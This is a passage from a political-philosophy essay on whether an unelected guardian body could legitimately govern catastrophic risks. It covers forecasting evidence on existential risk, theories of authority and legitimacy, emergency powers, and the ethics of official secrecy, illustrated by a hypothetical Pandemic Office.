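| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
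| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

A gap this large could determine a guardian's policy. In a world of eight billion people, a measure that halved the risk of extinction would save 240 million lives in expectation on the experts' median estimate, but 40 million on the superforecasters'. Whoever chose the panel would therefore largely determine how much the public should sacrifice.

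Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of argument. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions where they could not be proved wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

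The gap may also reflect who took part more than what they knew. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. Just over half of the experts dropped out. The wording of a question can also change estimates enormously. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction at about 5 per cent when answering in percentages and about one in 15 million when answering in odds. The experts and superforecasters did not take that test, and they may be less easily swayed by wording.

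Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores shorter-range forecasts on the first 38 questions with known answers. Experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. This supports the claim that some people judge such matters better than the average voter.

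However, individual participants in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will be right until one happens, so this result is not a reason to replace judgement with such rules. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to pool many people's judgements. A small closed body would find that harder to do. Accuracy on the scored questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so a guardian cannot use the record so far to decide whether to believe the 6 per cent or the 1 per cent.

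Experts did forecast AI progress better than superforecasters. On four measures, they had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent from superforecasters. One of these outcomes was an AI system's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. But experts also expected more progress in climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about technology, which would explain both results.

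*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and their error was slight. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.

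Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey was a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. Forecasters in the same survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

Most of the errors Todd describes happened because AI improved faster than people expected, so they are not many independent tests of who forecasts well. They do suggest that knowing a field helps when it is changing quickly, which is when a guardian would most need foresight. But anyone choosing AI guardians by their forecasts over those 18 months would have picked the heads of AI companies, the people such guardians would have to restrain.

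### Whose idea of a catastrophe?

A forecast of existential risk depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the usual definitions contain the values of a small, unrepresentative group. It identifies three beliefs behind these definitions. Transhumanists see value in humans developing into beings with longer and richer lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, which can mean creating more people. Strong longtermists hold that people sometimes ought to choose whatever is expected to be best for the very distant future.

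Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They expect that many people would find it counterintuitive to put such a future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, though they have only limited evidence of what most people think. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true, but they object to relying on a single such view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

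These scholars could be defended as exploring ideas rather than ruling, but Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars deliberately seek influence and are getting it, for example in a report by the United Nations Secretary-General. The philosopher Toby Ord offers a more substantial defence. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential but leaves open what that potential is. He argues that humanity should first make itself safe and then settle the question in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot tell whether their potential is safe until they know what it is. They also doubt that anyone could reach safety without choosing between conflicting values, as governments had to do during the COVID-19 pandemic.

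Philosophers have also proposed ways of acting under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. Cremer and Kemp welcome this work but note that total utilitarianism tends to dominate once the future population is large. Suppose someone gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being true and thinks that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, which the paper gives as a low estimate. In the simplest version of the method, those possible people still count as much as 100 trillion actual people, more than ten thousand times the present population.

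The critique is weakest on extinction itself, which Cremer and Kemp accept that most moral views would count as terrible. A guardian that only had to stop billions of people from being killed could therefore rely on values that nearly everyone shares. If it had to protect humanity's potential, its members would decide what to ban based on their own ideas of a good future. They would disagree, for example, about whether slowing technology down is a safety measure or is itself the catastrophe to be prevented.

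### Could there be moral experts?

If the few people who hold a value are right, it may not matter that they are few. Shaveko (2024) uses this point against Dahl's *Democracy and its critics* in *Демократия и содержательная справедливость*, a Russian article on democracy and justice. If moral truths exist and people can discover them, some people are probably better at it than others, as in any other field. If no such truths exist, that still doesn't imply that everybody should have a vote. Shaveko adds that candidates seldom debate justice in election campaigns, because they mostly compete to seem trustworthy and capable.

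Dahl argued that people who consult a doctor remain free to ignore the advice. Shaveko replies that voters do not choose who may practise medicine. Other professionals judge whether a candidate is qualified, and they could do the same for people who govern. Even if nobody can identify the wisest tenth of 1 per cent, it should be possible to exclude the least competent 10 or 20 per cent.

This is a good answer to people who think moral expertise is impossible, but it helps a guardian institution less. Shaveko himself says that moral specialists would not automatically gain the right to impose their views. Licensing works in medicine because doctors broadly agree about what a competent doctor does, and outsiders can see whether patients recover. Moral philosophers can recognise a well-made argument, but they disagree about fundamental theories, so a board of them could certify that two candidates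 who disagree both reason well without knowing which one is right.

### Predicting what people will do

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman criticises technocracy (rule by experts on the basis of their technical knowledge) without assuming that democracy is better. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), he argues that technocrats need to know how widespread a problem is, what causes it, which remedies work and what downsides those remedies will have. Most remedies are laws that work by changing how people behave. To predict their effects, technocrats must know how people will interpret them, and people with different ideas will interpret the same law differently.

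Friedman thinks some prediction is possible because schools and the mass media give people many ideas in common. He wants social scientists to study what particular groups believe, much as a historian of ideas would, instead of assuming that everyone responds to incentives in the same way. He also warns of a "spiral of conviction", in which experts notice and remember information that fits their existing view, and so may grow more certain of a mistake as they learn more.

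Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path with great precision, and what people think doesn't change it. The effects of a ban on dangerous research are harder to predict because they depend on how people respond. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, banning physics would lead excluded students to guess at the secret, and Ćirković fears that surveillance would create new attackers. Someone could understand every detail of a weapon and still misjudge how people would react to attempts to control it.

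Friedman is not much more hopeful about voters. He thinks they tend to judge policies by the intentions behind them and overlook the chance that the policies will backfire. He also admits that nobody can say in advance whether technocrats' mistakes will outweigh the good they do. Where possible, he would prefer to let people leave arrangements that make them unhappy, because they know more about their own unhappiness than officials do. Nobody could leave the territory of a worldwide guardian, so it could not learn about its failures from people leaving.

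### Which decisions expertise covers

Deciding whether to ban experiments that make flu viruses more contagious would involve all of these problems. Virologists can say which mutations are likely to help a virus spread, and engineers can estimate how often a laboratory's air filters fail. On these questions, they should overrule public opinion. Accident records give some idea of how often viruses escape, but they are a poor guide to the chance that an escape would kill a billion people. The best available way to estimate that chance is probably to pool forecasts from people with different backgrounds and publish how much they disagree.

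Virologists have less of an advantage in predicting whether scientists would obey the ban, move abroad or continue in secret. The scientists subject to it may know more about that than the officials do. Specialists also cannot determine how many deaths from ordinary flu, because vaccines arrive late or never, are worth accepting to make a pandemic less likely. That depends on how people weigh a certain loss against an uncertain one, and the people who would bear the losses have as good a claim to decide as anyone.

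Experts can contribute their knowledge as advisers, or as officials whose powers the public can take back. Some decisions, such as whether a radar signal is a real attack, leave no time for consultation, but a legislature can choose in advance who will make them and replace those people later. Superior technical knowledge is therefore a strong reason to delegate some tasks, but it does little to justify making the delegation permanent. A defender of guardians would still have to show that knowing better gives guardians a right to rule.

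## Could a guardian that rules well be legitimate?

Imagine an international body, the Pandemic Office, whose members serve for life. It has stopped two outbreaks that would each have killed millions. It now forbids every experiment that makes flu viruses more contagious, and nobody can appeal. Suppose its members have the superior knowledge and virtue that guardianship requires, and are also kind.

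A virologist whose work the ban stops may have good reason to obey even if the Office has no right to rule, because her experiments are dangerous. If the Office did have that right, she would have a further reason to obey, one that doesn't depend on whether the particular rule is good. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call such reasons content-independent. Someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules, for example, has a content-independent reason to follow even a rule she thinks is silly. If the Office is legitimate, the virologist should give weight to its orders even when she thinks it has made a mistake.

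### Judging authority by its results

In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, the philosopher Richard Arneson argues that a democratic government, when legitimate, is legitimate because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. On this view, the right to vote is a means to good government. The same reasoning favours an undemocratic body if it would do better, and Arneson (2019) discusses scenarios that morally require nondemocracy.

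The Office looks like a good candidate because it has saved millions of lives, but Arneson's test compares it with every feasible alternative, including the same Office with an appeal panel. Suppose the flu experiments have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 20 million people. A ten-year ban would then save about 200,000 lives on average. Suppose also that ten years of experiments would have a 5 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saved two million people. Blocking that research would lead to 100,000 deaths on average, so the ban would still be worth having. If the chance of a vaccine were 15 per cent, the ban would lead to 300,000 deaths on average and do more harm than good. An appeal panel would give outside scientists a chance to show that the Office had misjudged the chance of a vaccine.

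A defender could stipulate that the Office never gets such numbers wrong, in which case appeals could only do harm, but this assumes infallibility, which is much more than competence. Gerlsbeck (2013), in *Experimental Democracy*, also judges political authority largely by its results, but he notes that people often do not know which policy will work or agree on what would count as success. He therefore favours systems that try out policies, notice failures and adapt. Various bodies can make the first decision, so long as citizens keep effective control and their feedback can change that decision. Someone who cares only about results could reject the Office for this reason, without believing that anyone has a basic right to a vote.

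### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also thought that authority had to be useful, but he asked whether it was useful to each person it claimed to bind. He called this the service conception, and returned to it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). It sets two main conditions for authority. First, a person would act better on the reasons she already has by trying to follow the authority's directives than by not trying. Second, under the independence condition, the matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

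Raz illustrates both conditions with laws on the safety of medicines. Experts know better than he does which drugs are dangerous, so following these laws helps him avoid harming himself and others. If the laws served drug companies instead of patients, they might have no authority over him. Unlike the safety of drugs on the market, whether to accept a treatment may well be a personal matter, and a patient may be right to insist on deciding it even if an official would choose better. Choosing a spouse is another example, at least in cultures where part of the value of a marriage is that the couple chose each other. *The Service Conception* (Kirby 2017) explains the independence condition by the value of autonomy, since people partly create their own lives through their choices and nobody can do this for them.

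The flu ban seems to meet both conditions. The virologist already has a reason not to risk killing millions of strangers, and the Office is better than she is at judging the risk. Her research is an important part of her life, but it also endangers other people's lives, so the decision is more like one about drug safety than one about marriage. Once the Office has weighed the reasons for and against, she should let its ruling replace them, much as the parties to a dispute accept a judge's verdict and stop arguing the case.

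This is the best philosophical case for the Office, but it supports less authority than the Office claims. Raz held that a body has authority only over matters where it meets his conditions, and he expected most governments to have less authority than they claim. The Office might have authority over flu experiments but none over whether someone must be vaccinated. The argument also doesn't show that the Office's rulings must be final, since people have a duty to obey many courts whose decisions they can appeal.

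Raz added that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that the people subject to an authority must be able to find out by reasonable inquiry that it meets the conditions. Otherwise, any belief in it would be haphazard. This requirement is hard for a body that prevents disasters to meet. The public sees only that two pandemics did not happen, which it would also have seen if the Office had done nothing and been lucky. So even though the Office did stop them, it would lack authority on this account unless outsiders could examine the evidence.

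Placani doubts that even meeting the conditions is enough to make an authority legitimate. Meeting them would give people a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but not necessarily a reason to believe that it is. The virologist might obey the Office as a sensible working policy and still think it had no right to give her orders.

Other critics think that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, such as consent or membership of a community. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot explain where democratic authority comes from. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, compares Raz with the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who held that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. If Wolff is right, neither the Office nor any elected government has a right to rule, so illegitimacy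 would be a poor reason for preferring one to the other.

### The father and the good despot

Immanuel Kant did not think that kindness could justify a ruler's power. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, he called paternal government the greatest despotism imaginable. Such a government treats its subjects as children who cannot tell what is good for them and must wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy. Kant argued that each person has a right to seek happiness in their own way as long as they leave others the same freedom, so a ruler who chooses for them violates that right even if he chooses well.

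This argument doesn't help the virologist much, because the Office is stopping her to protect other people rather than for her own good. Her experiments might kill people who never agreed to the risk, and Kant thought the state could use force to stop some people from violating others' freedom. The public has a better complaint if most people would accept a small risk from the experiments in the hope of a better vaccine, and the Office refuses because it thinks they would regret it. The Office would then be treating them as children.

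Kant would also have objected to making the ban permanent. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he argued that a contract in which clergymen bound themselves for ever to a fixed creed would be void, because one generation has no right to prevent the next from extending its knowledge or correcting its errors. However, Kant gives opponents of guardians only limited support, because he denied that subjects may ever resist a ruler by force and instead defended their freedom to complain in print.

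John Stuart Mill discussed the good despot in chapter 3 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides Mill's case for democracy into three arguments: democracy forces rulers to consider most people's interests, leads to better-informed decisions, and improves citizens' characters. If a ruler is already kind and competent, only the argument about character still applies.

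Mill asked what sort of people would grow up under a despot who managed everything well. He expected them to lose the ability to manage their common affairs and their interest in doing so, because few people think hard about public questions when their opinions can have no effect. He concluded that in a civilised country a good despotism does more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. His example was the despotism of Augustus, which he said prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

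He also doubted that a despot could stay both good and absolute. Suppose the Office lets scientists publish freely about the ban, and most of them come to think it is a mistake. If the Office gives way, it starts to share its power. Otherwise, it must either silence them or govern against permanent opposition.

In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund opposes rule by the wise but does not think we can refute it by arguing that taking part in politics improves citizens' characters. If authoritarian rule prevented many atrocities, he argues, even a considerable improvement in character would hardly make up for losing that protection. He adds that participation is unlikely to improve people unless they can hope that the system will serve their aims, so defenders of democracy still have to show that it makes reasonably good decisions.

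Estlund is right about the Pandemic Office. Preventing two pandemics is worth a good deal of passivity, and people who have no say over flu experiments can still govern themselves in everything else. Mill's argument would be much stronger against a body that ran most of public life. The Office would still do some damage within its own field, though. Young scientists would have little reason to study whether the ban was wise, and if the Office later became corrupt or incompetent, hardly anyone outside it would know how to replace it.

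Mill himself, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, defended despotic rule over peoples he considered uncivilised. A guardian could easily make the same exception to self-government for a public it considered unready.

### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that would hold even if the Office did no damage. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree when they are dominated, meaning that someone else can interfere in their choices without having to consider their interests and opinions. The slave of a kindly master may always do as he likes, but only because his master lets him, and he would be wise to keep his master in a good mood. Similarly, even if the Office has never forbidden the virologist anything without good reason, she can only hope that it never will, and she may think twice before criticising it.

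The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that how free people are depends on how likely others are to interfere with them. On their view, if the Office is certain to stay good, the virologist has lost little more than the freedom to do these experiments. This disagreement is about what freedom is, and no experiment could settle it. Pettit's view fits better with what most people think about slavery, since few would say that slavery is acceptable if the master is reliably kind.

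Pettit's theory also gives the public a reason to restrain the virologist. If she can make a virus that could kill millions and nobody can stop her, she has unchecked power over them. Abolishing the Office would expose the public to domination by whoever ran the most dangerous laboratory.

His solution is interference that people control. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and asks him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the owner demands the key one evening, the friend refuses. The friend is interfering but does not dominate the owner, because the owner set the terms and can end the arrangement the next day. The Office could likewise hold out against public opinion for months without dominating anyone, if the public could eventually change its powers or dismiss its members. Because the public can do neither, it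 has alienated its authority rather than delegated it, which is the same distinction Dahl drew.

### From expert to boss

Estlund grants defenders of guardians that political questions can have true answers and that a few people know those answers much better than everyone else. Denying either would mean relying on very controversial philosophical claims. But he disputes the assumption that the others can recognise the wise well enough to make it legitimate to put them in power.

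Politics, like moral philosophy, has no agreed test of success, such as whether the car runs after a mechanic has worked on it. Some citizens may still identify the wisest candidate correctly. But Estlund thinks that rulers owe every reasonable person a justification they can accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who is wisest.

In a later book, *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund calls the step from knowing better to having a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Brennan concedes that a nutritionist who knows better still may not force a diet on anyone. To justify authority, Estlund requires an argument acceptable to all qualified points of view, so one qualified objection defeats it.

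The Office would come closer to passing than a philosopher-king would. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pandemics, so its aim is almost as clear as the mechanic's, and it has succeeded twice. If it published its evidence, a reasonable person could hardly deny that it was good at recognising dangerous viruses. But she could still deny that it was the best judge of how much medical progress to give up for safety, and the ban also depends on that judgement.

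The result of the test depends on which points of view count as qualified. If every coherent one does, probably no government passes, because anarchists object to all of them. Estlund therefore needs a narrower set, but if it includes only views that already favour political equality, the test assumes much of what he wants to prove. He thinks democracy can pass because equal votes do not require anyone to accept that other people are wiser. Even without an exact test, it seems fair to demand, as he does, that someone who forces people to obey be able to give them more justification than that she is right.

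### A standard short of democracy

No world electorate exists to vote out the Office's members, and if legitimacy required one, hardly any international body would be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane therefore look for a lower standard that bodies such as the World Trade Organization could meet. They hold that a global institution is presumably illegitimate unless democratic states that respect people's rights continue to consent to it. The consent of states in general is not enough for them, since many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to confer. But weak countries are often in no position to refuse, and people outside the democracies have no say, so Buchanan and Keohane add other requirements.

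The first is minimal moral acceptability. An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. A ban on flu experiments need not violate any of these. The next is comparative benefit. An institution must provide something that people could not otherwise get, and its claim is weaker if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching to it would not be too burdensome. The Office has a strong claim here, though we again have to compare it with a version that allows appeals.

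Integrity requires an institution's conduct to match its stated aims and procedures. Buchanan and Keohane cite the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme as a failure of integrity. The programme let Iraq, which was under sanctions in the 1990s, sell oil to pay for food, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The most serious allegation was that the UN's own overseers had not followed its procedures for accountability. An honest Pandemic Office would meet this requirement.

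Such a guardian would fail on openness to challenge. Buchanan and Keohane think that an institution must let outsiders dispute what it is for, whom it answers to and by what standards. Ordinary accountability is not enough, because an institution may answer to the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been very accountable to its largest donors, but that does not ensure that it considers the people its decisions affect. An institution must also justify its important policies in public and release enough information for independent groups to check them. If it persistently refuses, people should presume that it is illegitimate, much as a buyer should be suspicious of a used-car dealer who will not let a mechanic inspect the car.

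They accept that too much openness can do harm. Negotiators may take more extreme positions when the public is watching, for example, so the presumption in favour of openness can be overridden. The Office could keep the recipe for a virus confidential and still let outsiders challenge the ban.

Even this standard may be too low for a guardian. Buchanan and Keohane wrote it for institutions that generally cannot use force. The Office would have to send inspectors into laboratories and arrest people who defied it, so it should need a stronger justification than the World Trade Organization does.

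### If the alternative is extinction

A defender of the Office can reply to all the objections so far that legitimacy is worthless if everyone is dead. There is a lot of truth in this, since nobody can vote, appeal or enjoy freedom from domination after human extinction. Even a tiny reduction in risk would be extremely valuable. In a world of eight billion people, if abolishing appeals cut the annual risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives a year on average, without counting future generations. It would be hard to justify letting that many people die so that virologists could have a hearing.

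But abolishing appeals might not reduce the risk. The ban could stay in force during an appeal, so a hearing would not expose anyone to the virus. Appeals would increase the danger only when the panel wrongly lifted a ban, and would reduce it when the panel lifted a ban that was holding up a vaccine. The net effect depends on how good the panel's judgment is compared with the Office's. Nobody could measure a difference in risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, so the Office would be asking people to give up a protection they were sure of in return for a benefit it could not demonstrate.

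The reply also covers fewer cases than it seems to. COVID-19 killed well under 1 per cent of the world's population. A pandemic several times worse would be a disaster, but most people would survive it and still have to live under the Office. An argument about extinction cannot justify every order the Office gives to prevent a smaller catastrophe.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution that fails one or two of their three main criteria (moral acceptability, benefit and integrity) might still be legitimate if no feasible alternative existed and having no institution would be "sufficiently grim". Their example is a body that lacks integrity but provides important protection for basic human rights. But they also require reason to believe that the institution has the resources and the political will to correct its failing. The Office gives people much less reason to believe this because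 it refuses all appeals.

### Emergency acts and permanent offices

Suppose the Office learns that someone will release a virus tonight that could kill everyone. It has no legal power to enter the laboratory, but it breaks in and destroys the samples. Almost everybody would agree that it acted rightly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a similar example of a hiker who is caught in a blizzard and breaks into an empty cabin to survive. The hiker is justified, but owes the owner compensation and does not get to keep the cabin. Similarly, the Office's good reason for breaking in tonight does not give it a right to run the laboratory from now on.

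Some emergencies create real authority, as well as justifying force. Raz thinks that people at the scene of an accident have a moral duty to follow whoever can take charge of the rescue, because saving lives depends on coordination. Estlund describes a flight attendant who orders a passenger to help the injured after a crash. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but Estlund argues that it would be wrong to refuse, and that this is enough to put him under her authority. On either account, her authority comes from the crash, so she could not still give him orders a month later.

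A defender of guardians might answer that with catastrophic risks the emergency never ends. Another dangerous virus could appear at any time, and Bostrom argues that the means of stopping it may have to be ready beforehand. This is a good reason to have a permanent office, and cities have permanent fire brigades for the same reason. Firefighters can break down a door without a vote, but a council can replace the fire chief, and people can complain if the brigade had no reason to break the door. The flight attendant had authority after the crash without anybody's consent because there was no time to arrange anything better. If a danger lasts for decades, there is plenty of time to choose officials, limit their powers and hear complaints.

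Mill accepted that a free people might need a temporary dictator in an extreme emergency, but only if the dictator used all of his power to remove the obstacles to the people's freedom, as Mill believed Solon had done in Athens. John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) had gone further, allowing rulers to act without legal authority, and sometimes against the law, for the public good. But Locke also repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to their people's liberties. People let a good ruler exceed his powers because they can see that he means well, and his successors then claim the same powers as a right. The Office's two successes could lead to the same result even if its present members never abused the trust they had earned.

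A ruler can reduce that danger by asking for judgement afterwards. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not sitting. Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and spent public money without its approval, and he let the army hold people without bringing them before a court. In July he explained these actions to Congress and asked it to ratify them. It approved the military measures in August, but did not pass a law on the detentions until 1863. Lincoln was already fighting a war by the time he asked, so Congress was not entirely free to refuse, but he treated the decision as one that Congress had a right to make.

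The Pandemic Office could do the same. It could impose a ban overnight, publish as much of its evidence as was safe, and let a court or an assembly of states decide within a few months whether to keep the ban and whether to keep the officials. The Office could then act as fast as an emergency requires. The court or assembly would need to know that the Office had acted, and to know enough about its reasons to decide whether it had been right.

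## May such a body act in secret?

The Pandemic Office's members might object that telling people about their work would make it harder, and sometimes they would be right.

Public warnings about a weapon can draw attackers' attention to it. In a 1999 memo, found on a computer that an American journalist bought in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Publishing the details of a defence can also help people get round it. If the Office announced that it checks every order for synthetic DNA longer than 200 letters, someone building a virus could order shorter pieces and join them together.

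Warnings can also do harm by frightening people. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen imagines that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention finds an unknown virus in one part of the country and does not yet know how dangerous it is. An early announcement would let people take precautions, but it might also cause panic and turn people against those infected.

### Operations, policies and existence

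The Office could hide an operation, such as which laboratory it will inspect tomorrow, or a policy, such as when it would seal off a city. It could also hide its own existence, or at least its real function, as the Eternals do by posing as traders.

The practical reasons for secrecy are strongest for a guardian institution's operations and weakest for its existence. An attacker would gain a great deal from knowing about tomorrow's inspection. Knowing that inspectors exist would help him much less, and might even deter him. A guardian nobody has heard of cannot deter attackers or ask the public for information, though it can still catch them.

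Pozen takes a related distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that officials are hiding something but not what it is. It is deep if outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about. Many secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, who they are, how much they know and when they find out. Suppose that only the CIA's leaders and a few White House officials know of a plot to kill a foreign prime minister. Telling some Justice Department lawyers would make the secret shallower, even if the public still knew nothing, because the lawyers' main job is to enforce the law and they might object. A guardian that hid its existence from everyone outside would be keeping about the deepest secret possible.

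### The case for deceiving the public

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes the noble lie to make citizens care for their city and accept their places in it. They would be told that they grew inside the earth, and that the god who made them put gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. His companion Glaucon says the first generation would not believe this, but later ones might. Socrates also wants the rulers to rig the lottery that pairs men and women for breeding, so that the losers blame their luck. He compares such lies to drugs, which only doctors should handle. The rigged lottery is closer than the myth to how a secret guardian would work, because it hides what the rulers do, while the myth misleads people about why they rule.

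The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick gave a more careful defence in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He argued that an act can be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly, because of how other people would respond. A few lies may do more good than harm, but if everyone came to think such lies legitimate, people would feel less reluctant to lie and lying would spread. Sidgwick thought universal celibacy would also be disastrous, but people can safely say that celibacy is permissible because most will want to marry anyway. He applied the same reasoning to his own argument and concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

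Philosophers call a morality esoteric if some people ought not to know or believe its true principles. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick's acceptance of esoteric morality. They argue that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or recommend in public. They think this also helps answer people who reject consequentialism because some of its implications repel them. A society may be better off if its members disapprove of a kind of act, even though such an act is occasionally right.

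Suppose a ship is carrying 20 people infected with a virus that would kill millions if it reached land, and the Office can stop it only by sinking the ship. If the public found out about the sinking, the crew of the next infected ship would hide their symptoms, and the virus might get ashore. On Sidgwick's reasoning, it could be right to sink the ship as long as nobody ever knew.

That condition is hard for a permanent body to meet. Suppose a hidden guardian always has 500 members, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that it stays hidden for 50 years is 0.9999^25,000, or about 8 per cent. With only 50 members, it would be about 78 per cent, but 50 people could hardly watch the world's laboratories. Pozen suggests that deep secrecy may itself encourage leaks, because staff who object have few people to complain to. His example is Thomas Tamm, a Justice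 Department lawyer who telephoned the *New York Times* about a secret surveillance programme under President George W. Bush. If people discovered that a guardian had been sinking ships, they might not believe its next warning, even if it was true, and a consistent utilitarian has to count that harm too.

Trust can suffer even before anyone exposes a particular secret. The economist Bryan Caplan, who returns to the subject in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, accuses Singer of telling a noble lie by understating how much his principles require people to give to charity, to avoid putting them off. Whether or not that is fair, listeners who know that a speaker accepts esoteric morality can't easily tell whether he is saying what he thinks. They would have the same difficulty with every public statement by a guardian institution that accepted it.

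### Could the policy survive being known?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced the principle it was acting on, other small states would unite against it and the plan would fail, which Kant took as a sign that the plan was unjust. He did not think that every policy that passes the test is right, and a ruler too strong to resist could announce almost any plan and still carry it out.

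The policy of sinking infected ships fails this test, since it works only if crews do not know about it. But the test also seems to condemn secrets that nobody objects to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) gives the example of a police raid on a local mafia, which would be useless if the police announced the date. They could announce the more general principle that they sometimes make surprise raids. However, Kant did not specify how general the principle should be, so the Office could describe its policy as doing whatever is necessary to prevent pandemics, and many people would approve.

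The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why publicity would defeat the policy. On his version of the test, defeat by publicity counts against a policy only if people would frustrate it at least partly for morally good reasons. It therefore doesn't count against a secret raid on gangsters, who have no good reason to escape, but it does count against secretly drowning sick passengers, who have a very good reason to resist. Both answers are sensible, but the test requires a judgement about whose resistance is justified, and that is often what people are arguing about.

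John Rawls applied a similar requirement to the basic principles of a society. Under his publicity condition, everyone must be able to know the principles of justice and to know that everyone else knows them. This excludes any principle that works only if some people are ignorant of it. One reason for the condition is that people cannot freely accept rules they do not understand. Another is that people are more likely to support institutions they can see are just.

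De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject a requirement of this kind for morality in general. The philosopher Brad Hooker defends it against them in *Publicity in morality* (2010), where he considers the idea that moral rules must be suitable for teaching people and for justifying one's behaviour to others. A guardian uses force on people, and they have a claim to know on what principle, even if it is hard to see why anyone would have to know about a morality that only ranks outcomes. So someone could agree with Sidgwick about a private lie and still deny that officials may govern by principles they must conceal.

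Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. He objected to an elite living by one morality while arranging for everyone else to believe another. Luban thinks Sidgwick went further, because he also wanted to conceal this arrangement, and calls the result "conspiratorial utilitarianism". People under a hidden guardian would not know that they had one, unlike colonial subjects, who knew that they had a governor.

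A defender could answer that these names are insulting but don't show that deceiving people to save their lives is wrong. Luban's better argument is that the deceivers may not be wise. The wise are few and leaders are few, he points out, but that doesn't make the leaders wise. That depends on how a society selects them, and nobody outside a hidden order could examine how it chose its members.

### How secrecy affects judgement

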